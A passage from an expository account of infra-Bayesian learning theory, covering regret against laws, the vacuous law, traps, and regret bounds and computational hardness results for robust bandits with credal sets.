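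Adding the law "every bit is 0" to the agent's hypotheses would expose the mistake, because the policy has a regret of 0.5 against that law. The protection an agent gets from low regret therefore depends on how well its laws describe both the favourable and the dangerous parts of the world.

### Why optimal policies learn

Now let the agent have a list of laws Λ₁, Λ₂, … and a prior ζ that gives them probabilities adding up to 1. The expected regret of a policy is

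ζ(Λ₁)Reg(π, Λ₁) + ζ(Λ₂)Reg(π, Λ₂) + …

An optimal policy minimises this sum. Since the best guarantee under each law does not depend on the agent's choice, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising the prior-weighted average of the guarantees V(π, Λᵢ). With finitely many actions and observations, an optimal policy always exists.

A family of policies, one for each γ, learns a class of laws if its regret against every law in the class tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The class is learnable if such a family exists. A prior is non-dogmatic if it gives every law in the class a positive probability. The central theorem is that if a countable class is learnable and the prior over it is non-dogmatic, the optimal policies learn the class. Kosoy and Appel proved this in their sequence, and Gelb later wrote a more detailed proof. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding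 Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) prepares readers for the classical version of the theorem, which has single environments in place of laws.

The class is learnable by assumption, so the proof starts from a family of policies that learns it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret never exceeds 1. For any small positive number e, we can pick finitely many laws that together have prior probability of at least 1 − e/2. The remaining laws contribute at most e/2 to expected regret. When γ is close enough to 1, the family's regret against each of the chosen laws is below e/2, so its expected regret is below e. An optimal policy's expected regret is no higher than the family's.

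It remains to get from the average to the individual laws. No term in the sum is negative, so for each law

Reg(π, Λᵢ) ≤ (expected regret) / ζ(Λᵢ).

The prior probability ζ(Λᵢ) is positive and stays fixed as the expected regret tends to 0, so the regret against each law must also tend to 0.

Suppose the guessing game has two possible laws, the even-bits law and "even-numbered bits are 1, the rest is arbitrary". An agent can guess 0 on the second bit and then guess that every later even bit will match the second. Its regret is 0 against the first law. It makes one avoidable mistake against the second law, so its regret there is about 0.001 with a horizon of 1,000 rounds and a millionth with a horizon of a million. The two laws therefore form a learnable class, even though the agent never learns anything about the odd bits.

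### The vacuous law

The vacuous law allows every possible sequence of observations, whatever the agent does. In the guessing game, Murphy can then make every guess wrong, so every policy guarantees a payoff of 0 and has zero regret. The law is trivially learnable because every policy learns it, but learning it doesn't raise the guaranteed payoff above 0.

The effect of adding the vacuous law to the two even-bit laws depends on how the agent combines the three laws. In the table, the vacuous law has prior weight w = 0.9 and the other two have 0.05 each. The values are long-run guarantees, calculated from the definitions above. The last column treats all three laws as one set and takes its worst case.

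| Policy | Even bits are 0 | Even bits are 1 | Vacuous law | Average under the prior | Worst case of the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Always guess 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Guess 0 on the second bit, then copy it on even bits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Under the prior, the policy that learns is twice as good as the other two. Any other w below 1 would change the averages but not their order. In the union, all three policies guarantee 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that learns. It would have had a reason if the union contained only the two even-bit laws, as it did with the pair of mirror-image bandits. Adding the vacuous law removes that reason because the vacuous law contains every world that the other laws allow.

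An agent's beliefs remain imprecise when it gives the vacuous law a prior weight. The prior over laws is equivalent to a single credal set over histories, and each member of this set is a mixture of one distribution from each law, weighted by the prior. Murphy can choose the distribution from each law separately, so the worst member of the set gives exactly the prior-weighted average of the separate worst cases. The prior fixes each law's share of the mixture, and Murphy cannot reduce it. Wasserman's mixtures guaranteed a share to a fixed prior in the same way.

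### When the agent can play safe

The vacuous law does affect the agent's choices if some action has a guaranteed reward. Suppose the agent can pass on any bit and receive 0.3. Under the vacuous law, always passing is the only policy with zero regret, since passing guarantees 0.3 and any guess could earn nothing.

Let the even-bits law have prior probability p and the vacuous law 1 − p. One policy is to pass on odd bits and guess 0 on even bits until a guess fails, then pass forever. Under the even-bits law it earns about 0.65 per round, compared with 0.3 for always passing. Under the vacuous law, the worst Murphy can do is make the first guess fail, which costs the agent 0.3 once. If the horizon is H rounds, testing the pattern is worthwhile when 0.35pH is greater than 0.3(1 − p), or roughly when

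H > 0.86(1 − p)/p.

The agent needs a horizon of about 85 rounds when p = 0.01 and about 860,000 when p is one in a million. For any positive p, an agent with a long enough horizon runs the test, as the theorem requires. An agent that applied maximin to the union would never run the test, however long its horizon, because testing slightly lowers its guarantee.

Watching the bits without guessing does not help the agent decide. Suppose its horizon is too short for the test to be worthwhile, and it has watched a thousand even-numbered bits that were all 0. The vacuous law still allows the next even-numbered bit to be 1. A plan to start guessing at that point has the same ratio of possible gain to possible loss as a plan to start with the second bit. The agent therefore either starts guessing at once or never does.

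This is belief inertia again, now between hypotheses. If the rival hypothesis were that the bits are fair coin tosses, each 0 in an even position would double the odds of the pattern, and twenty would multiply them by about a million. But the vacuous law assigns no probabilities to the bits, so no sequence can count against it. The agent still learns because a failed test does little harm over a long horizon.

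Kosoy and Appel describe infra-Bayesianism as building on imprecise probability, but neither their introduction nor Gelb's introductory account of learnability cites the near-ignorance results of Walley or of Piatti and colleagues. These authors therefore do not compare infra-Bayesianism with those results. In the terms of those results, an agent with a non-dogmatic prior over laws is not nearly ignorant about which of its laws holds. Before seeing any bits, it gives the statement "every even-numbered bit is 0" a lower probability of at least p.

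The prior weight p thus plays a similar role to δ, the limit that keeps the imprecise Dirichlet model away from extreme priors, but reducing p can slow learning much more. Making δ a thousand times smaller added only one or two results to the number needed with a good test, whereas making p a thousand times smaller in the guessing game requires a horizon about a thousand times longer. The extreme Dirichlet priors assign probabilities to the observations, so evidence against them accumulates, but none accumulates against the vacuous law.

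Element-wise updating would make matters worse, because the lower probability that the second bit is 0 would drop from p to 0 once the agent saw the first bit. The even-bits law leaves the first bit arbitrary, so the credal set includes mixtures in which that law's component gives the observed bit probability zero. Conditioning such a mixture on the bit removes that component and leaves only the vacuous law's. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by evaluating whole policies before it sees any bits.

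### Why use probabilities for the laws?

Readers of Gelb's account questioned the combination of probabilities and worst cases. One commenter, who had discussed the definition of regret with Aram Ebtekar, counted three levels of uncertainty: probabilities within each environment, Knightian uncertainty over the environments in a law, and probabilities again over the laws. The commenter understood the reasons for the first two but found it strange to return to probabilities for the third.

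Kosoy replied that expected regret and worst-case regret are both standard measures in reinforcement learning, and that both carry over to laws. Her papers with Appel use only worst-case bounds, which hold for every law in a class and need no prior. If the agent has a prior, expected regret is a natural measure of its ability to learn, because it is the gap between the agent's performance and that of a policy that knew the true law from the start.

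The commenter then asked how an agent could justify probabilities for its laws when the theory assumes that the true environment is missing from its hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the class probably still contains a useful law that describes the truth more coarsely. An agent could start with a simplicity prior over exact hypotheses, which is impossible to compute with, and replace each hypothesis with a manageable law that includes it. For example, an exact description of every bit might become "even-numbered bits are 0, the rest is arbitrary". Each law takes over the prior probability of the hypotheses it replaces, so the vacuous law would receive the probability of all the hypotheses in which the agent can find no usable regularity.

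Kosoy also suggested reading the prior's weights as expressing how much regret the agent will tolerate against each law, rather than as degrees of belief. Complex laws take longer to learn, so it makes sense to give them less weight. A single regret bound that covers every law is usually possible only if the laws' complexity is limited.

For example, suppose an agent enters one digit per round on a keypad and earns 1 in every round after it enters the correct code. Each possible code is a separate hypothesis. An agent that tries all codes in order of length finds any four-digit code within 43,210 rounds, which is less than half a per cent of a horizon of ten million. But it will not try any of the trillion twelve-digit codes within that horizon. The class is learnable because the agent can learn each code given a long enough horizon, but no single horizon is long enough for all codes.

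Using a prior weakens the regret bound for improbable laws, because the last step of the theorem's proof divides by the law's prior probability, ζ(Λᵢ). Kosoy calls the resulting factor a "1/probability coefficient". If expected regret is 0.001, the regret against a law with prior probability 1/4 is at most 0.004. For a law with prior probability 1/1,000 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under a simplicity prior that halves a law's weight for each extra bit in its description, twenty extra bits weaken the bound by a factor of about a million.

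An optimal policy can have this much regret. In the game with the option to pass, if p is one in a million and the horizon is 100,000 rounds, the optimal policy is always to pass. Its expected regret is 0.00000035, and its regret against the even-bits law is that figure divided by p, or 0.35.

### Sets of priors over laws

Kosoy also suggested replacing the single prior over laws with an infradistribution, which would allow ambiguity about the laws as well as within them. She calls the resulting measure "infra-Bayes-regret". It equals expected regret when the infradistribution is a single prior, and worst-case regret when it is the set of all priors.

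An agent that is completely ignorant about which law is true can still learn if it minimises its worst-case regret instead of maximising its worst-case reward. In the game with the option to pass, always passing has a regret of 0.35 against the even-bits law. Testing the pattern has no regret against that law and, with a horizon of 1,000 rounds, a regret of 0.0003 against the vacuous law. The agent therefore tests the pattern without needing a value for p.

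This solution makes the agent's behaviour depend on how it divides its uncertainty into laws. The vacuous law already allows every world in which the even bits are 0. If the vacuous law were the agent's only law, always passing would have no regret. Listing the even-bits law separately holds the agent to a higher standard in those worlds, so the agent has to choose which patterns should have their own law. A prior over laws requires the same choice, and also a weight for each law.

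Another commenter, Pathak, had expected the definition of regret to use credal sets differently. He proposed keeping ordinary environments as hypotheses and representing uncertainty about them with a credal set of priors. The agent would then minimise its maximum expected regret over these priors. This approach also has expected regret and worst-case regret as special cases, and Pathak wondered whether it was what Kosoy meant.

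Pathak accepted the objection that his proposal does not address the problem infra-Bayesianism was designed to solve. Regret against an environment compares the agent with someone who knows that environment exactly. If the even bits of a sequence are all 0, that person would guess every bit correctly and earn 1 per round. If the odd bits could be anything, the agent can guarantee only 0.5 per round, so its worst-case regret stays at 0.5 per round however long it plays. Regret against the even-bits law compares the agent with someone who knows only that the even bits are 0, and the agent can do as well as that person.

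### Traps

Some classes are impossible to learn even without ambiguity. Suppose the agent must press a red or a blue button in the first round. In one environment, red leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and blue to a reward of 0. In the other environment, the effects are reversed. The agent gets no information before it chooses and cannot undo its choice. Whichever button it presses, its regret is close to 1 in one of the two environments, and a longer horizon does not reduce it. Choosing by a fair coin flip would still leave an expected regret of about 0.5 in each.

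A trap is an action with irreversible consequences of this kind. The costly arm in the experiment by Aryal and colleagues was not a trap, because the loss did not affect what the agent could earn in later rounds. Traps are a problem for both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. Pressing the button that the prior favours is still an optimal policy, but the theorem about learning does not apply because the class is not learnable.

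Proofs of learnability therefore need an assumption that mistakes are reversible. One version divides time into episodes, with nothing carrying over between them. Another assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. Neither assumption is realistic for an agent that could be destroyed.

The two button environments can be combined into a single law, and the class that contains only this law is learnable. Murphy can now pick the environment after seeing the agent's policy, so both buttons guarantee 0 and both have zero regret. The agent is no more likely to press the right button than before, because only the standard that defines its regret has changed.

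## Regret bounds for bandits with credal sets

Optimal policies learn every learnable class of laws, but that theorem does not establish which classes are learnable or how many rounds learning takes. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) answered both questions for a class of bandits whose arms have credal sets instead of fixed probabilities. Later papers call these problems robust bandits. The adversary has the same options in every round, so traps cannot arise.

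### The game

The agent knows the arms, the possible outcomes and the reward r(x, y) for each arm x and outcome y. It also knows a class of hypotheses, each of which gives every arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. One hypothesis is true, but the agent does not know which. In each round the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's true credal set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The adversary's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, including the arm just picked.

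Let v(x) be the lowest expected reward that arm x can give under the true hypothesis, and let V be the highest of these values over all arms. The regret after T rounds is

TV − (expected total reward).

As with regret against a law, this compares the agent with one that knew the true hypothesis.

Research on adversarial bandits usually measures regret against a higher standard, the total that the best single arm would have earned against the adversary's actual choices. By that standard, the maximin agent that never tried arm 1 could have regret of 0.3 per round, although its regret in Kosoy's game is zero.

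With a small number of arms, an agent can meet the higher standard of low regret against the best arm in hindsight. The Exp3 algorithm keeps this regret to about √(kT) for k arms, apart from logarithmic factors. The arm with the best guarantee would have earned at least V per round on average, so the same bound holds in Kosoy's game. With infinitely many arms, the agent needs some assumption that connects them, usually that the reward in each round is a linear function of the arm. Kosoy assumes only that the credal set depends on the arm in a regular way, so the adversary can still respond to a tiny change of arm by choosing a completely different outcome within that set.

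In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day to reduce waiting. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is an unknown constant, but the split between the two roads can depend on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. A small change in timing might send everyone down the other road, so waiting times need not change smoothly with the timing. The credal set is the same for every timing, since it contains all distributions with that expected total. In the worst case, every driver from the neighbourhood takes the road with the longer average wait.

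### Linear hypotheses and the optimistic algorithm

Kosoy's main results concern linear hypotheses. Under such a hypothesis, an arm's credal set contains every distribution whose mean outcome satisfies certain linear equations. When the outcomes are colours, the mean outcome is the list of their probabilities. The coefficients of the equations depend on the arm and are linear in the unknown parameters.

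"The two kinds of trip add up to 0.6 on average" qualifies because it is an equation, but "This arm gives a reward with probability between 0.3 and 0.7" is a pair of inequalities and does not qualify if the agent sees only its reward.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly, averaging the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to narrow the set substantially. It then removes every hypothesis whose equations the average violates by more than sampling error could explain, and repeats the process with those that remain.

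The algorithm assumes the most favourable hypothesis still in the set and the least favourable behaviour by the adversary under it. As long as the true hypothesis remains in the set, the chosen hypothesis implies a minimum reward of at least V. If the arm yields that minimum, the agent has no regret. If it yields less, the average outcome must violate the chosen hypothesis's equations, because every mean outcome that satisfies them earns at least the minimum. The agent therefore incurs regret only while it is collecting evidence against the hypothesis it chose.

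Kosoy proved that the regret of IUCB is at most of order

R × (1/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √T,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T. Here D_Z is the dimension of the space of parameters and D_W is the number of independent equations, while R and S describe the geometry of the hypotheses. The number of arms does not appear. Average regret per round falls in proportion to 1/√T, so the class is learnable.

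Regret grows even more slowly if misleading hypotheses are easy to rule out. A hypothesis is misleading if its best guaranteed reward is at least as high as the true hypothesis's, but the arm it ranks best is actually inferior. The two hypotheses allow different sets of mean outcomes for that arm, and the gap g is the smallest distance between these sets over all such pairs. If g is positive, regret is at most of order R²S⁻²D_Z⁴D_W^(5/3)/g times log T. Between 10,000 and 100 million rounds, √T grows a hundredfold while log T only doubles. The result covers some repeated games against an opponent in which the agent does not know the payoffs, for which an earlier optimistic algorithm had only a √T guarantee.

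### What S and R measure

S describes how much a small error in the equations can change an arm's guaranteed reward. Suppose a draw can be red, blue or green, and the agent earns 1 for blue. Under one hypothesis, the chance of red is one hundredth of the difference between the chances of blue and green. Since the chance of red cannot be negative, blue must be at least as likely as green, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. If the equation is wrong by 0.001, blue can be less likely than green by 0.1, and the guarantee can fall to 0.45, a change fifty times the size of the error.

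S is the smallest value of a ratio of two distances, taken over all arms, hypotheses and points that satisfy the equations but lie outside the set of possible outcomes, for example because one of their probabilities is negative. The ratio is the point's distance from the set of possible outcomes divided by its distance from the nearest possible outcome that does satisfy the equations. S cannot exceed 1, and in the example with red it is about 0.02. A small S greatly increases the number of draws needed, because fifty times the precision takes 2,500 times as many draws.

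If the set of possible outcomes is a ball, S can be zero. This happens, for example, when a line touches a unit disc only at its top. Moving that line down by 0.0001 lets the outcome shift sideways by 0.014. For a line at height 0.6, S is 0.8, and the same move shifts the points where the line meets the disc's edge sideways by less than 0.0001.

R is the size of the largest parameter vector, measured on a scale set by how strongly the equations respond to the parameters. It is large when hypotheses differ in ways that hardly show up with one arm but matter greatly with another.

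Kosoy proved that no algorithm can avoid some dependence on S and R. To show this for S, the thesis constructs problems of dimension D in which S falls no faster than 1/T. Every algorithm's average regret over these problems is at least of order T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). The exponent is 0.8 for D = 11 and 0.98 for D = 101. As S approaches zero, the equations in this construction turn into inequalities. So for hypotheses made of inequalities, no regret bound with a fixed power of T below 1 holds in every dimension.

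In the construction for R, only arms almost exactly perpendicular to a hidden direction guarantee a good reward, and the outcomes of the other arms barely depend on that direction. If R grows like T^(3/2), the good arms are so hard to find that regret grows in proportion to T.

| Quantity | Growth of IUCB's bound | Growth that no bound of this form can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds T | √T | √T |
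| Dimension of the parameters D_Z | D_Z² | D_Z |
| 1/S | 1/S | faster than any power of 1/S below 1/2 |
| R | R | R^(1/3) |
| Number of equations D_W | D_W^(5/6) | none known |

The differences between the columns mean that better algorithms may exist. In ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case, an older algorithm achieves a bound proportional to the dimension, while IUCB's bound is proportional to the square of the dimension.

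Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory beyond linear bandits to decisions with any kind of observation. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which weighs the regret of a decision against the information it yields, to hypotheses made of convex sets. Their upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below 1. They also improved the best known bounds for robust linear bandits and for robust reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions. Neither the paper nor Kosoy's thesis covered computation time.

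### Averages and a growing ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, took up the question of computation. They study a special case in which the arms form a ball, the outcomes form a ball and the reward is linear in both. Under each hypothesis, the mean outcome y of arm x satisfies

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where the matrices B and C and the vector d are unknown. They admit only hypotheses for which S is at least some positive cutoff.

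Their simpler algorithm combines the arm and the outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y). The equations hold exactly when w lies in a certain linear subspace, so the agent must learn enough about that subspace. If it could observe mean outcomes without noise, each surprising observation would reveal a new direction of the subspace, and the surprises would end once it had seen every direction.

With noise, a single outcome reveals no direction with certainty. The algorithm therefore divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds and plays one arm throughout each block. The average outcome of a block differs from the average of the adversary's true means by about 1/√n. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of vectors w that it treats as possible, starting with a tiny ball of radius 1/√n. Each block then has four steps:

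1. For every arm x, find the outcomes y for which (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid. These are the agent's current guess at the means the adversary can choose.
2. If some arm has no such outcomes, play it. Otherwise, play the arm with the highest worst-case reward over its guessed means.
3. Average the n outcomes to get ȳ.
4. If (1, x, ȳ) lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise leave the ellipsoid alone.

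IUCB starts with every hypothesis and removes some, whereas this algorithm starts with almost no possible outcomes and adds those it has evidence for. Both are optimistic, because an adversary with fewer options can do less damage.

If a block leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, its average outcome was among the guessed means, so the agent earned at least the worst-case reward it expected. That reward was at most about 1/√n below V, because the ellipsoid never extends further than about 1/√n from the true subspace, and S limits how much such an error can reduce the reward. Over the block's n rounds, the regret is therefore at most about √n. With T/n blocks, the total is at most about T/√n.

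A block that stretches the ellipsoid may have regret of order n, but the number of such blocks is only of order log n, because each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of more than √2 and bounded arms and outcomes limit that volume. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret is at most n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means a hundred blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of order 10,000.

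Fixed blocks waste rounds on arms that are clearly disappointing. Kosoy and Pathak's better algorithm checks the average after every round. It treats every outcome as possible but adds a penalty to the reward of outcomes far outside the ellipsoid, so that they seldom determine the worst case. A block ends when its length times the squared distance of the average, measured relative to the ellipsoid, reaches 1, so larger distances end blocks sooner. This lowers the regret to order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, or about 1,000 for a million rounds on the same rough count. No algorithm can do much better, because regret of order √T is unavoidable even in ordinary linear bandits. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their accumulated notes.

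Choosing the arm means finding the maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum. This leaves a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm with low regret for any of them would make it possible to solve a large family of problems in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

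| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Cy + Bx + d = 0 | polynomial time |
| Simplex | Ball | the same | polynomial time, using Exp3 on the corners |
| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | the same | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | the same | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | C may depend on the arm | NP-hard |

The simplex is the natural outcome set for marbles, since its points are the possible lists of probabilities for the colours. IUCB's regret bound covers this case, so an agent can get enough information from a reasonable number of draws. But computing which arm to play is difficult when there are many colours and the arms have many dimensions.

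In the NP-hard cases in the table, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. For the cube, each corner corresponds to a way of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups, and the guaranteed reward rises with the number of links between the groups. Finding the division with the most such links is a standard NP-hard problem. Someone who knew the hypothesis could simulate the game, let a low-regret agent play it and pick one of the agent's arms at random. That arm would probably be close to the best, so learning to play with low regret must be at least as hard as finding the best arm when the hypothesis is known.

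Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. In another example, each hypothesis names a group of k nodes and the best arm is that group, so planning is easy. In every round, the adversary shows the agent a whole network, which is consistent with any group whose members are all linked to each other. To keep its regret low, the agent would have to find such a group, which is also NP-hard.

### Why noise does not prevent learning

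The imprecise Dirichlet model stops learning if observations have any chance of error, while IUCB learns from outcomes that are noisy in every round. The main reason is that IUCB compares every hypothesis with the average outcome and drops those that fit badly, much as threshold updating drops priors. This is not element-wise updating, so the theorem of Piatti and colleagues does not apply.

The medical test with a 1 per cent error rate shows the difference. If a proportion θ of patients is ill, a test is positive with probability 0.01 + 0.98θ, which is linear in θ. The class can contain every θ from 0 to 1 inclusive. After 10,000 negative results, an agent that compares hypotheses in this way can drop every θ above about 0.01, whereas the imprecise Dirichlet model still gives an upper probability of 1, from the same data, that the next patient is ill.

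This success depends on assumptions the agent makes in advance. The adversary must satisfy the same equations in every round, and a limited number of parameters determines those equations. Someone ignorant about whole sequences of outcomes could not assume this. The reward also depends only on the arm and the outcome that the agent sees. If the reward depended on a patient's true health and the test's error rate were unknown, no number of results would show whether a positive rate of 5 per cent meant that 5 per cent of patients were ill or that the test was often wrong.

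An agent can also achieve low regret without identifying the true hypothesis. In the traffic example, suppose residents always divide evenly between the beach and the cinema. The agent cannot tell whether the number of trips on each road is fixed or only the total. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this is harmless, because the agent need not learn directions that the adversary never uses. The agent can set the lights for an even split and get the reward it expects. If the residents later crowd onto one road, the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid and the agent adjusts. The agent loses some reward each time this happens, but it can happen only a few times.

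For this reason, the class can even include the vacuous hypothesis, in which B, C and d are all zero and the equations hold for any outcome the adversary chooses. The regret bound still holds. Unlike an agent that applies maximin to the union of all the hypotheses, Kosoy and Pathak's agent still tries arms whose only advantage depends on a pattern, because it seeks low regret against every hypothesis.

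### Is S a limit on extreme priors?

The requirement that S be positive resembles the restriction that let the Dirichlet model learn, which kept each category's prior mean at least δ away from 0 and 1. Both conditions keep the agent away from a boundary where a tiny error can overturn its conclusions, and both guarantees of learning disappear as the margin shrinks to zero. Kosoy proved a result that strengthens the resemblance. If the outcomes are categories and a credal set contains a distribution that gives every category a probability of at least δ, then S for that credal set is at least δ.

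But this result needs only one such distribution in the credal set, whereas the restricted Dirichlet model excludes every prior with a mean below δ. S can also be large without such a distribution. A hypothesis that fixes the chance of red at exactly 0 contains no distribution that gives red a positive probability, yet its S is 1, the best possible value. Kosoy proved that S is also 1 for any hypothesis that fixes the probability of a single event, at any value from 0 to 1. The hypothesis that set the chance of red at one hundredth of the difference between blue and green had an S of only 0.02, although it allowed all three colours. A shallow angle between the equations and the edge of the set of possible outcomes makes S small, and extreme probabilities don't necessarily produce one.

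The two margins also affect the speed of learning very differently. With a good test, a much smaller δ barely slowed the Dirichlet model, but making S a thousand times smaller multiplies IUCB's regret bound by a thousand, so the agent needs about a million times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. On the other hand, δ is part of the agent's beliefs and has to be chosen before any evidence arrives, whereas the agent can run Kosoy and Pathak's √T algorithm without knowing S, although the regret bound depends on it.
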